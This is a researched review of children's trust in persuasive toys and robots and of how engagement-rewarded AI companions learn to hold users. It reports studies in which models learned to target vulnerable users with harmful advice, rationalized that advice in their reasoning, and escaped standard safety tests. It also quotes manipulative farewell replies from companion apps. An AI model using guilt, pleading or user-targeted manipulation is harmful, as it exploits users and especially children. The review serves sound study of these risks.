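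### The doll that children scolded

A second experiment, *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018), used a single toy of a kind children might own. It studied 40 children aged 4 to 10 with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. The doll could not see or move, and a researcher controlled what it said through a phone app.

Each child first watched five short videos on a tablet and judged whether an action was "OK" or "not OK". Two questions were moral, about teasing and hitting another child, and three were about conventions, such as standing up during story time or wearing a costume to daycare. Next, some children played tic-tac-toe with the doll and others with an adult. Then they answered the questions again, after the doll or the adult had spoken first and called everything OK. A control group answered twice with no partner. The researchers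 counted how often a child switched from "not OK" to "OK".

The adult had more influence overall, but the doll had some too. The table gives the p-value for each comparison with the control group. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the partner had no effect.

| Compared with the control group | Adult (14 children) | Doll (12 children) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.004 | 0.048 |
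| Conventions | 0.012 | 0.142 |
| Moral questions | 0.208 | 0.033 |

By the usual significance cut-off of 0.05, the adult changed children's judgments only about conventions, and the doll changed them only about morals. Williams and colleagues found this surprising, because children usually give way more easily on conventions. It would also be worrying if a doll could talk children out of thinking that hitting is wrong without changing their views on costumes.

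The evidence for that contrast is thin. Only 12 children sat with the doll, each answered only two moral questions, and with six comparisons, one p-value could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. A clear effect on moral answers and an unclear one on answers about conventions also doesn't show that the effects differ. The children with the doll changed both kinds of answer about equally often. The safer conclusion is that the doll shifted some answers, but less strongly than an adult did.

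The second task tested disobedience in 31 of the children. A researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked her not to look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to look, first by mentioning the surprise in the box and finally by telling her directly to open it.

The doll almost completely failed to persuade children to open the box early. Six of the eight children who did so were among the 12 sitting with the adult. The children with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for those on their own and 4 minutes 58 seconds for the eight with the doll. Most of the children with the doll objected to its suggestions throughout. One boy, called Casey in the paper, moved the box out of its reach and said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty."

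These results suggest that children don't simply believe whatever a toy tells them. Some seem to have treated the doll as a younger child who didn't know the rules yet, and corrected it. Others may have been playing along to see what would happen. One child stared at the doll after its first "I think it's OK" and stuck to "not OK", then looked at it again on the next question and answered "OK" from then on. The child could have been conforming or testing the doll, and it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

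The children's opinions of the doll didn't predict what they did either. A boy called Avery in the paper never agreed with Cayla and often told it off, but afterwards he said that it always told the truth and was "a very nice doll". So a parent who asks whether a child trusts a toy may learn little about whether the child obeys it.

A toy that says it is lonely at bedtime is closer to the box task than to the questions on the tablet, because a parent has told the child to sleep and the toy is encouraging the child to stay awake. The box task suggests that an adult's clear instruction can remain effective even after the adult has left the room. But Cayla was tempting children to break a rule for their own benefit, and many children know from experience what to say to a naughty friend. The lonely toy is more like a sad friend, who is harder to scold.

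### Sympathy for a robot

Children aged nine and older feel for a robot that pleads. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that researchers secretly controlled. Robovie greeted each child by name, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 percent of the children gave. Then another experimenter interrupted the game to put the robot in a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it was scared: "It's dark in there, and I'll be all by myself."

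The researchers interviewed each child for 50 minutes afterwards. Of the children, 54 percent thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, 98 percent thought it would be wrong to do that to a person, and none objected to doing it to a broom.

| Share of children who thought that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
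| they would need to comfort Robovie if it said it was sad | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

The children's sympathy for Robovie had limits. Only 14 percent thought a person could not own it, and 11 percent thought a person could not sell it. Few thought it was simply alive, but 38 percent placed it between living and not living or said neither word fit. The 15-year-olds granted it less on nearly every question, though two-thirds of them still felt they would have to comfort it.

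Hardly any of the children acted on their sympathy. No more than 4 percent said anything while the experimenter was leading the robot away. This doesn't show that they felt little, because children seldom challenge an adult stranger who is in charge. But children can express a great deal of concern in an interview without it affecting what they do. Staying a few more minutes to comfort a toy at home would be much easier for a child than standing up to an experimenter.

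Children may also go along with a robot out of politeness. Robovie complimented every child on wearing orange shoes, whatever color the shoes were, and 58 percent didn't correct it. When asked why, 37 percent of those children said that they were being polite or that the situation was awkward. One said he didn't want to embarrass a robot he had just met. The children in the line test may have felt similarly when Snap, Crackle and Pop all chose the wrong line.

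Near the end of the interview, the researchers mentioned that another child thought somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie. That was true, and the wording invited agreement, but 81 percent of the children rejected the idea, with no difference by age. To recognize the bedtime toy's plea as a tactic, children would need to think of the people behind the toy, and most of these children, including the 15-year-olds, did not do this for Robovie even after a strong hint.

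Younger children will confide in robots too. In a preliminary study from 2011, Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati told children aged four to six a secret and asked them to keep it. The children then played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot, both of whom prompted them to reveal it. According to Williams and colleagues, the children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed about as much prompting. This suggests that a young child may be no more cautious with a machine than with a person, even though a toy with an internet connection can pass on what she tells it. It isn't evidence that robots are especially good at drawing out secrets, because young children are poor at keeping them from anyone.

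### Do children trust robots too much?

Developmental psychologists have a standard test of whether children trust accurate speakers more than inaccurate ones. A speaker names familiar objects, either correctly or with obvious mistakes, such as calling a cup a ball. The speaker then names an object the child has never seen, and the researchers note whether the child accepts the name.

Children as young as three do fairly well on this test with robots. Li and Yow (2024) ran it with 120 children in Singapore, aged 3 to 5, each of whom heard either a robot or an adult. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. Older children were equally wary of an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate human, but younger children were warier of the robot.

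Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar change with age. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with whichever was accurate. PsyPost described another study in which children preferred a reliable robot to a human and thought it was smarter, although they had met both only in online videos.

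This is reassuring about misinformation but less so about persuasion. The children were judging whether a speaker got facts right, which they could check against what they already knew, but they have no way to check a toy's claim that it is lonely. A toy that is always right about dinosaurs will also earn their trust, whatever its maker is trying to get them to do.

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021), the only meta-analysis on the subject, combined 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17. It examined whether children trust a robot more when it looks or behaves more like a human. It did not estimate how much children trust robots, so it is less helpful here than its title suggests. It separated social trust, such as believing that a robot will keep a secret, from trust in the robot's competence.

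On average, human-like features raised social trust by 0.18 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.38) and trust in competence by 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41). Neither estimate differs reliably from zero. When the researchers analyzed the two kinds of trust together, the competence estimate fell to −0.26 and was statistically significant. The competence estimate is unreliable because its direction depends on the choice of model.

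The underlying studies were too small. Stower and colleagues calculated that a typical one had about an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they found, and that a study comparing two groups would need around 500 children in each. Only two of the 20 studies followed children over several meetings, which is a more serious gap than sample size for a product that a child may talk to every night for months. Trust might grow as the toy becomes familiar, or it might fade as the novelty wears off.

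### Children with language-model toys

Since 2025, researchers have begun to observe children with toys that make up their own replies. These studies don't compare groups, so they can't measure how much a toy influences children, but they do show how children treat a toy that can say almost anything.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026) describes a study of the youngest children, in which researchers filmed 14 of them at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this affection might just be vivid imagination, as it often is with a teddy bear.

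In some exchanges, Gabbo failed to comfort children or play with them, which is a different danger from holding their attention too well. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines provided. When a three-year-old said he was sad, it misheard him, said it was "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. When another three-year-old handed it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present. Several children became visibly frustrated.

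Older children became more critical when a toy disappointed them. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave Gabbo and two other Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions. At first the children were curious and tried to work out whether each toy was something like a peer, an authority or a companion. But the conversations often broke down, and the toys' apparent intelligence didn't fit their cuddly form. The children kept playing, but they tested and provoked the toys and became increasingly hostile.

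Children had more control in *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026). Over two weeks of lessons, 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five elementary schools each designed a talking version of a toy they already owned, choosing its job, personality and rules, and then chatted with it. Most gave their toys kind personalities and supportive roles. Their questions were mainly about who the toy was and what it knew. When a toy didn't behave as they expected, they usually corrected it and kept trying, but few went back to change its settings.

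Schoolchildren can be demanding critics of a talking toy, as some were with Cayla. But both groups had encouragement that a child alone in her bedroom lacks. Dangol and colleagues worked with an established design club whose members were used to criticizing technology alongside adults. In Xiao and colleagues' lessons, the teacher could make a toy give wrong facts on purpose so that the children would learn to question it.

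Children also criticized the toy for its mistakes. They asked whether it knew things, remembered things and stayed in character, and they grew suspicious when it didn't. This doesn't show whether they would question a toy that worked well and was very nice to them. Some of the resistance in these studies may come from faulty microphones and awkward replies, and could fade as the toys improve.

### Fixed scripts and learned tactics

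No one had set up Cayla or the Nao robots to hold a child's attention, and neither learned from the children. The Naos gave their scheduled answers whatever the child did, and Cayla's operator went through five prompts in a fixed order. The experiments therefore measure how susceptible children are to tactics that researchers chose in advance.

A learning agent with the same goal as Cayla's operator would not have stayed with a failing script, so the doll's failure does not show that a trained toy would also fail. Vollmer and colleagues warned that a learning system might misinterpret its data and cause unintended problems, but they could not test this with their robots. Testing it requires agents that learn from how people respond, including the few robots that have learned from children's engagement.

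The researchers also measured different outcomes than a companion AI company would. They counted wrong answers, changed opinions and opened boxes, and asked children how they felt about a robot being put in a closet. None tested whether children play longer when a toy says it will be lonely without them than when it just says goodbye.

The experiments also do not show whether children who recognize a tactic resist it better. After the line test, the experimenters told the children that the robots had been trying to "trick" them. They had not given the children a questionnaire, so there is no way to compare those who had suspected a trick with those who had not.

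## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for holding attention?

A learning agent's lines depend on what its developers count as success and which lines it happens to try, whereas the doll Cayla's were fixed in advance.

### The objective

Developers usually write a learning agent's goal as a sum of future rewards. For a policy π, the sum is:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the agent's first action, r₂ the reward after its second, and so on. E is the average over all possible outcomes, since the same reply will keep one child talking and bore another. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the largest J. For a companion agent, each r might be the minutes of conversation that follow a reply, or 1 if the user answers and 0 if not.

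The formula takes no account of why the user stays, so a good joke and a guilty conscience can earn the same reward.

The discount factor, γ, affects whether the agent learns to plead. Suppose that pleading gains a toy six minutes of play tonight, but the child then plays one minute less on every later night. If γ is 0.5 per night, the discounted later losses add up to one minute, so pleading gains five minutes overall. If γ is 0.9, they add up to nine minutes, so pleading loses three. But a higher γ doesn't necessarily protect the child. If pleading made her more attached and brought her back more often, an agent with a higher γ would plead more.

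An agent can also learn to manipulate people while pursuing an ordinary goal, without anyone asking it to. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a human teammate whether to put on protective gear. They assumed that a teammate who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends. The robot's only goal was to finish quickly and keep the teammate unharmed. When trust was low, it gave the wrong advice so that the teammate would do the right thing. Adding a reward for gaining trust corrected this without much loss in performance. Because the researchers assumed how a distrustful teammate would respond, the simulation isn't evidence about how people react to robots.

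### Comparing versions on live users

An A/B test is the simplest way for engagement to shape a product. A company writes two sets of instructions for the same chatbot, perhaps one to wish users goodnight and another to offer one more story. It randomly assigns users to the two versions and keeps the one they talk to for longer. This doesn't train the model, but after enough rounds the product may behave much as if the model had been trained to hold attention. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes chatbot engineers as constantly running some version of a randomized trial and updating their chatbots with the results.

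Software can also run the comparison continuously, sending more users to whichever version is doing better. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, did this with a small humanoid robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the software chose a speaking speed (slow, normal or fast) and a style (concise or detailed) for each visitor. The researchers ran it with three definitions of success: a satisfaction rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a farewell, and a conversation in which the visitor spoke at least twice.

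The robot learned different habits from each reward. When it was rewarded for satisfaction, it mostly spoke at normal speed. When it was rewarded for ending conversations properly, concise speech at normal speed did best, and fast, detailed speech failed on all eight attempts. When it was rewarded for keeping conversations going, the same fast, detailed speech succeeded 60 percent of the time, tied with slow, concise speech for the highest rate.

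Eight attempts are very few, and some of the winning styles were only a few percentage points ahead. The actions were harmless, since the robot could change how it spoke but had no lines designed to keep people there. Song and colleagues left age out of their analysis because they often couldn't tell who in a group was the main speaker. A mall robot with a childlike appearance probably met many children, but we can't tell from the results whether children responded differently.

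### Choosing the best of several replies

A second method, best-of-N selection, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N replies to a message, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies is easy to set up. It can only select from replies the model already tends to write, but selection alone can make a rare reply common. Suppose that 5 percent of the goodnight replies a toy's model writes mention loneliness, and that the reward model always scores those highest. With four candidates each time, the toy will mention loneliness 19 percent of the time. With sixteen candidates, it will do so 56 percent of the time.

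*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually open account of this method from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They then trained reward models on millions of excerpts from real chats, labelled by what the user did next. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and sent the one with the highest score.

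In the main experiment, the researchers tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users, and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
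| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model aimed most directly at keeping people talking lengthened conversations the most but raised return visits the least. Conversation length and return visits are therefore different kinds of engagement, and rewarding longer conversations is not the best way to bring people back. Return visits don't prove that users benefit, since people also go back to things they wish they could give up.

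In a separate test, a reward model with more training data lengthened conversations by 51 percent. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 70 percent, but no results table in the paper shows an increase that large. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" where some numbers should be. Choosing from sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14 percent but took roughly four times as much computation. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 percent.

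Irvine and colleagues measured how long people stayed but did not analyze what the winning replies had in common or report users' ages. The study is good evidence that rewarding engagement works in a live product, but it doesn't show whether the replies worked by being more entertaining or by pressuring users.

Companies can also use this method to produce training data. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. A scoring model picks the best of several replies at each turn of a generated conversation, and the company then trains the model it deploys on the results. A separate model estimates from a finished conversation whether the user will come back. The paper treats return visits as an outcome to measure and states that they are "not its objective". Chai did not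 make this distinction.

### Training the model itself

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that replies with high scores become more likely. A line that was rare at first can become common, so that the company no longer needs to generate several replies to find it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. They combined the reward for hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the results on live users.

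The version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28 percent more of them. Its tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But it also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its responses, up from 0.7 percent, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a version with a weaker reward for hearts answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The model had learned to say goodbye because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to earn one in the training data.

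Meta chose a signal that correlated with users returning, but training on it produced a model that hurried them to leave, nearly the opposite of what the lonely toy did. A reward connected with engagement therefore does not necessarily teach an agent to try to keep users from leaving. A reward for minutes or further messages is more likely to do so, because a farewell usually ends that reward.

The fullest account of training a social chatbot for engagement since Chai's also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, measured by breadth (roughly how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much they use them if they use them at all). Each version released to the public went through a seven-day A/B test.

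Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight versions. Seven of them raised breadth, by up to 8.8 percent, and seven raised depth, by up to 19.4 percent. The paper's detailed results show that six versions improved both measures, although the paper reports the number as seven. Five of the increases on each measure were statistically significant. One feature that helped was having a character send pictures without being asked. The version that introduced it raised breadth by 2.1 percent, although its other changes may have contributed.

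The training was less direct than these results suggest. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies paid annotators would find more engaging. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict what users would do, including whether they would write back within ten minutes. They used two of these to help select example replies for the chatbot to imitate, but kept them out of reinforcement learning because the chatbot could too easily exploit them. For instance, users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The paper compares this with the excessive flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

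Training too hard on an imperfect reward can raise a model's scores while making users less engaged. In 71 percent of comparisons on user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's. This was the highest rate for any release, yet real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta then set a limit of 65 percent for such comparisons, although a later version exceeded it and still did well with users.

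The training improved only the next reply, given the conversation so far. Such a system can learn a line that works at once, but it has no direct way to learn how to build attachment slowly over weeks. The researchers' main measures covered things like emojis, preachy language and needless refusals, so they would not reveal whether characters had begun to make users feel bad about leaving. The paper describes safety checks but doesn't mention users' ages.

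Chai and Meta have therefore both used engagement to choose or train companion agents. This establishes the first claim in the chain for them, but it remains uncertain for other companies. Nie and colleagues note that the methods behind Character.AI and Replika are still opaque, and makers of AI toys don't appear to have published anything comparable.

### Learning whom to manipulate

All of these results are averages over many users, and a good average can hide bad treatment of a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to single out vulnerable people. (The lead author is Marcus Williams, not the Williams who led the doll study.)

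Researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations with users played by another language model. The simulated users rated each conversation positive or negative. After each round, training made replies with positive ratings more likely and replies with negative ratings less likely.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Background text in each conversation suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

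Before training, the model almost never encouraged harm in this setting. When just 2 percent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harm with those users while still treating the other 98 percent properly. It did so even when the background did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so it could learn from other clues.

Such a small group is enough because a model that can tell the two groups apart doesn't have to trade one group's approval against the other's. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98 percent of users. The model gets the highest reward by encouraging only the gameable users, which gains their approval without losing anyone else's.

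Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this behavior, and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse on them than the original. When the researchers let a similarly trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable check either.

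Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. They also improved the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a different setting, where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a broken booking tool, this filtering led it to talk people out of their trips instead of lying that the booking had succeeded.

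It is unsurprising that the model learned to give harmful advice, since the researchers created users who reward it. The more informative findings are how few such users it took and how well the model confined the behavior to them. A gullible person simulated by a language model may be easier to identify than a real one, although a six-year-old talking to a toy would also be easy to identify.

A more serious limitation for companion agents is that the experiment rewarded approval rather than time. A child who stays because her toy seems sad adds minutes without approving of anything, so rewarding minutes seems likely to produce a similar result, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also found no evidence of long-term scheming. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training with up to ten turns became unstable and did not make the model much more harmful.

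Later work has come closer to studying real users but has not repeated this test. Han and colleagues trained a model on real reactions and found that it exploited them, but they compared types of conversation rather than types of people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) offers arguments rather than findings. It favors models that learn what each person wants, but warns that such models could tailor manipulation to an individual's emotional weaknesses and might gradually change what users want in ways that suit a company.

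### A worked example with adults and children

An invented example shows why it matters whether an agent can tell its users apart. When someone says goodnight, a companion agent can respond in one of three ways: a plain goodbye, a teaser ("I just remembered a secret about dragons") or a guilt appeal ("I'll be so lonely without you"). One user in ten is a child. The table gives the extra minutes each response produces.

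| Extra minutes | Plain goodbye | Teaser | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (90%) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Children (10%) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Average over all users | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

An agent that cannot tell users apart has to pick one response for everyone, and it will learn the teaser. The guilt appeal works very well on children, but adults recognize it as persuasion, which lowers its average reward, so in this case children benefit from being mixed in with adults.

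An agent that can tell users apart will give adults the teaser and children the guilt appeal, which raises its average only from 3.1 to 3.3 minutes. A manager looking at overall session length would hardly notice the change, but training favors this policy because it earns more reward.

The agent doesn't need to identify children very accurately. With these numbers, the guilt appeal beats the teaser in any group of users where more than half are children, so a high voice or an early bedtime might be a good enough clue. For the same reason, an agent that treats all users alike would learn the guilt appeal if most of them were children, as they are for an AI toy.

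The company might try to correct this by penalizing tactics that annoy people. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) describes a similar penalty for a customer-service chatbot, which learns when to ask people for information and loses reward if a simulated customer refuses to answer or shows annoyance.

Suppose the company subtracts 10 minutes for every complaint. Nobody complains about a plain goodbye. Among adults, 10 percent complain about the teaser and 50 percent about the guilt appeal, compared with 2 percent and 5 percent among children.

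| Extra minutes minus complaint penalty | Plain goodbye | Teaser | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Children | 1 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

The penalty makes the guilt appeal a very poor choice for adults, but the agent wasn't using it on them anyway. For children, it remains the best choice by a wide margin. If children complained as often as adults do, the guilt appeal would score only 1 with them and the teaser 3, so the agent would switch to the teaser. Users who cannot recognize a tactic don't complain about it, so feedback doesn't correct the agent's behavior toward the users who most need protection.

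With a penalty above 20 minutes per complaint, the agent would go back to plain goodbyes for adults, but the penalty would have to exceed 66 minutes before it stopped using the guilt appeal on children. A company that raised the penalty only until its adult users seemed content would therefore stop well before the children were protected.

The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Parents might complain for their children, but only if they overhear or read the conversations. Real children might also find a pleading toy tiresome, in which case the agent would learn to leave them alone.

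### Robot tutors that learn from children

Rewarding engagement can also serve children well, and the best examples are robots that teach. In 2016, Gordon and colleagues tested a robot called Tega that helped preschool children learn Spanish words in a tablet game. A camera tracked each child's face, and software estimated how engaged and happy the child was. The robot used those estimates as its reward and learned which kinds of encouragement suited each child.

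The study followed 34 children over two months. All the groups learned new words, but children whose robot adapted to them showed more positive emotion over time than those whose robot did not. The reported benefit of adapting was in the children's mood rather than in how many words they learned, which fits a reward based on their facial expressions.

In a study published in 2019, Park and colleagues rewarded a robot for a child's progress in language as well as the child's engagement. The robot and the child took turns telling stories, and the robot used the reward to learn which stories to choose. The 67 children were 4 to 6 years old and were bilingual or still learning English. Over three months in schools, some had this robot, some had a robot that followed a fixed series of stories, and some had no robot. The children whose robot adapted to them were more engaged than those with the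 fixed series. They also learned and remembered more of the target words than either of the other groups, and used more of the target sentence structures.

The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that adding progress to the reward explains their different results. But they suggest three conditions under which engagement is a fair stand-in for benefit. The activity was worth doing, so a child who paid more attention had more chance to learn. The robots could encourage a child or choose a story but could not beg her to stay, so they had only harmless ways of raising engagement. And engagement meant attention during a school activity, not how much of the day the child spent with the robot.

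A companion agent in a bedroom may meet none of these conditions. The conversation has no set end, the agent can say almost anything, and an extra half hour replaces sleep or time with other people. The agent may still do some good, especially for a lonely child, but the number of minutes doesn't measure that. In the tutoring studies, the researchers could tell whether the tutoring helped because they also tested what the children had learned.

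### Has anyone tested this on children?

Gordon and colleagues rewarded a robot for real children's engagement, and it learned how to encourage them during a lesson. But no published experiment appears to have rewarded an agent for how long children keep talking to it, given it the means to plead or tease, and recorded what it learned.

Chai and Meta both tested their systems on live users without reporting the users' ages, so the results may include data from teenagers or younger children. If so, the companies may hold records that could show whether young users responded to different replies than adults did.

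An open experiment with real children would be hard to justify, because the agent would learn how to keep them from leaving by practicing on them. Researchers could use simulated children instead, much as Williams and colleagues used simulated adults. But a realistic simulation would need data on how long real children stay after a plain goodbye, a teaser or a guilt appeal, and there seem to be no published figures.

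## What do companion products do to keep young users talking?

Researchers have published figures on how long adults stay after different replies to a goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how popular companion apps replied when a user tried to leave, then tested the same kinds of reply in experiments.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since it is easier just to close the app. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". Users said goodbye in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent in each of the other two collections. Most conversations therefore gave the app no goodbye to respond to, but goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the most engaged users said goodbye in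 more than half of theirs.

### How apps reply to a goodbye

To audit the apps, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user. After it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, the companion received a goodbye from a prepared list. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the companions' replies were real. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two members of the team judged whether each reply was manipulative.

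The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4 percent. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, had none, which lowers the average to 31 percent if it is included. The figure of "nearly half" in the paper's discussion section is too high.

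The most common type of these replies suggests that the user is leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone. But if we discard every reply of that type, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still count as manipulative.

### How long adults stayed, and why

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. They then had to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

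| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
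| Missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies fit more than one type. A sixth type, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3 percent of the manipulative replies, but the experiments did not include it.

All five replies kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14x" refers to the number of messages people sent after the missing-out line. That line added 82 seconds to the conversation, and the pleading line added 26.

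The participants then reported how they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the missing-out line. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because people sent a short retort and left. Psychologists call this urge to push back against control "reactance". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 adults, people enjoyed the prospect of continuing about equally after the missing-out line and after a plain farewell (57 and 58 out of 100 following a 15-minute chat). The line worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

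Many people were also polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants replied. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent the participant was courteous or otherwise softened their reply. One person reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". The children who didn't correct the robot Robovie about their orange shoes also gave politeness as a reason.

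The experiment may overstate the effect of one tactic and understate the effect of another. Anyone curious about the "one more thing" had to write back to learn what it was, so part of that line's success comes from how the conversation works. The participants were also paid strangers who said goodbye because the instructions told them to. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to matter little without an established relationship, so pleading might work much better on a child who has talked to the same companion for months.

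In an interview with Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are poor at detecting manipulation when it appeals to their fear of missing out. That is a little too strong, because the adults who read the exchanges rated that appeal as more manipulative than a plain farewell, though they didn't hold it against the app. A later summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived an intent to manipulate. This is some of the first evidence that recognizing a companion's tactic weakens it, at least for adults.

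The experiments show that some tactics raise engagement among American adults. The researchers leave adolescents to future work and did not study younger children.

### Longer relationships and the design of the apps

A single goodbye shows little about what happens over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats.

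The companions asked follow-up questions almost constantly and often asked for reassurance. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved it. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another woman's companion picked fights and blocked her, and she used up her free messages winning it back and had to pay for more.

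Other experiences were better. One companion told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people. Ten of the 16 participants were still in their relationships, and one thought his $40 was well spent because the companion helped his mental health. The sample is small and includes people who had already posted publicly about their companions. Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to users, but they studied conversations and did not observe the design decisions. Five participants were dating general-purpose assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek).

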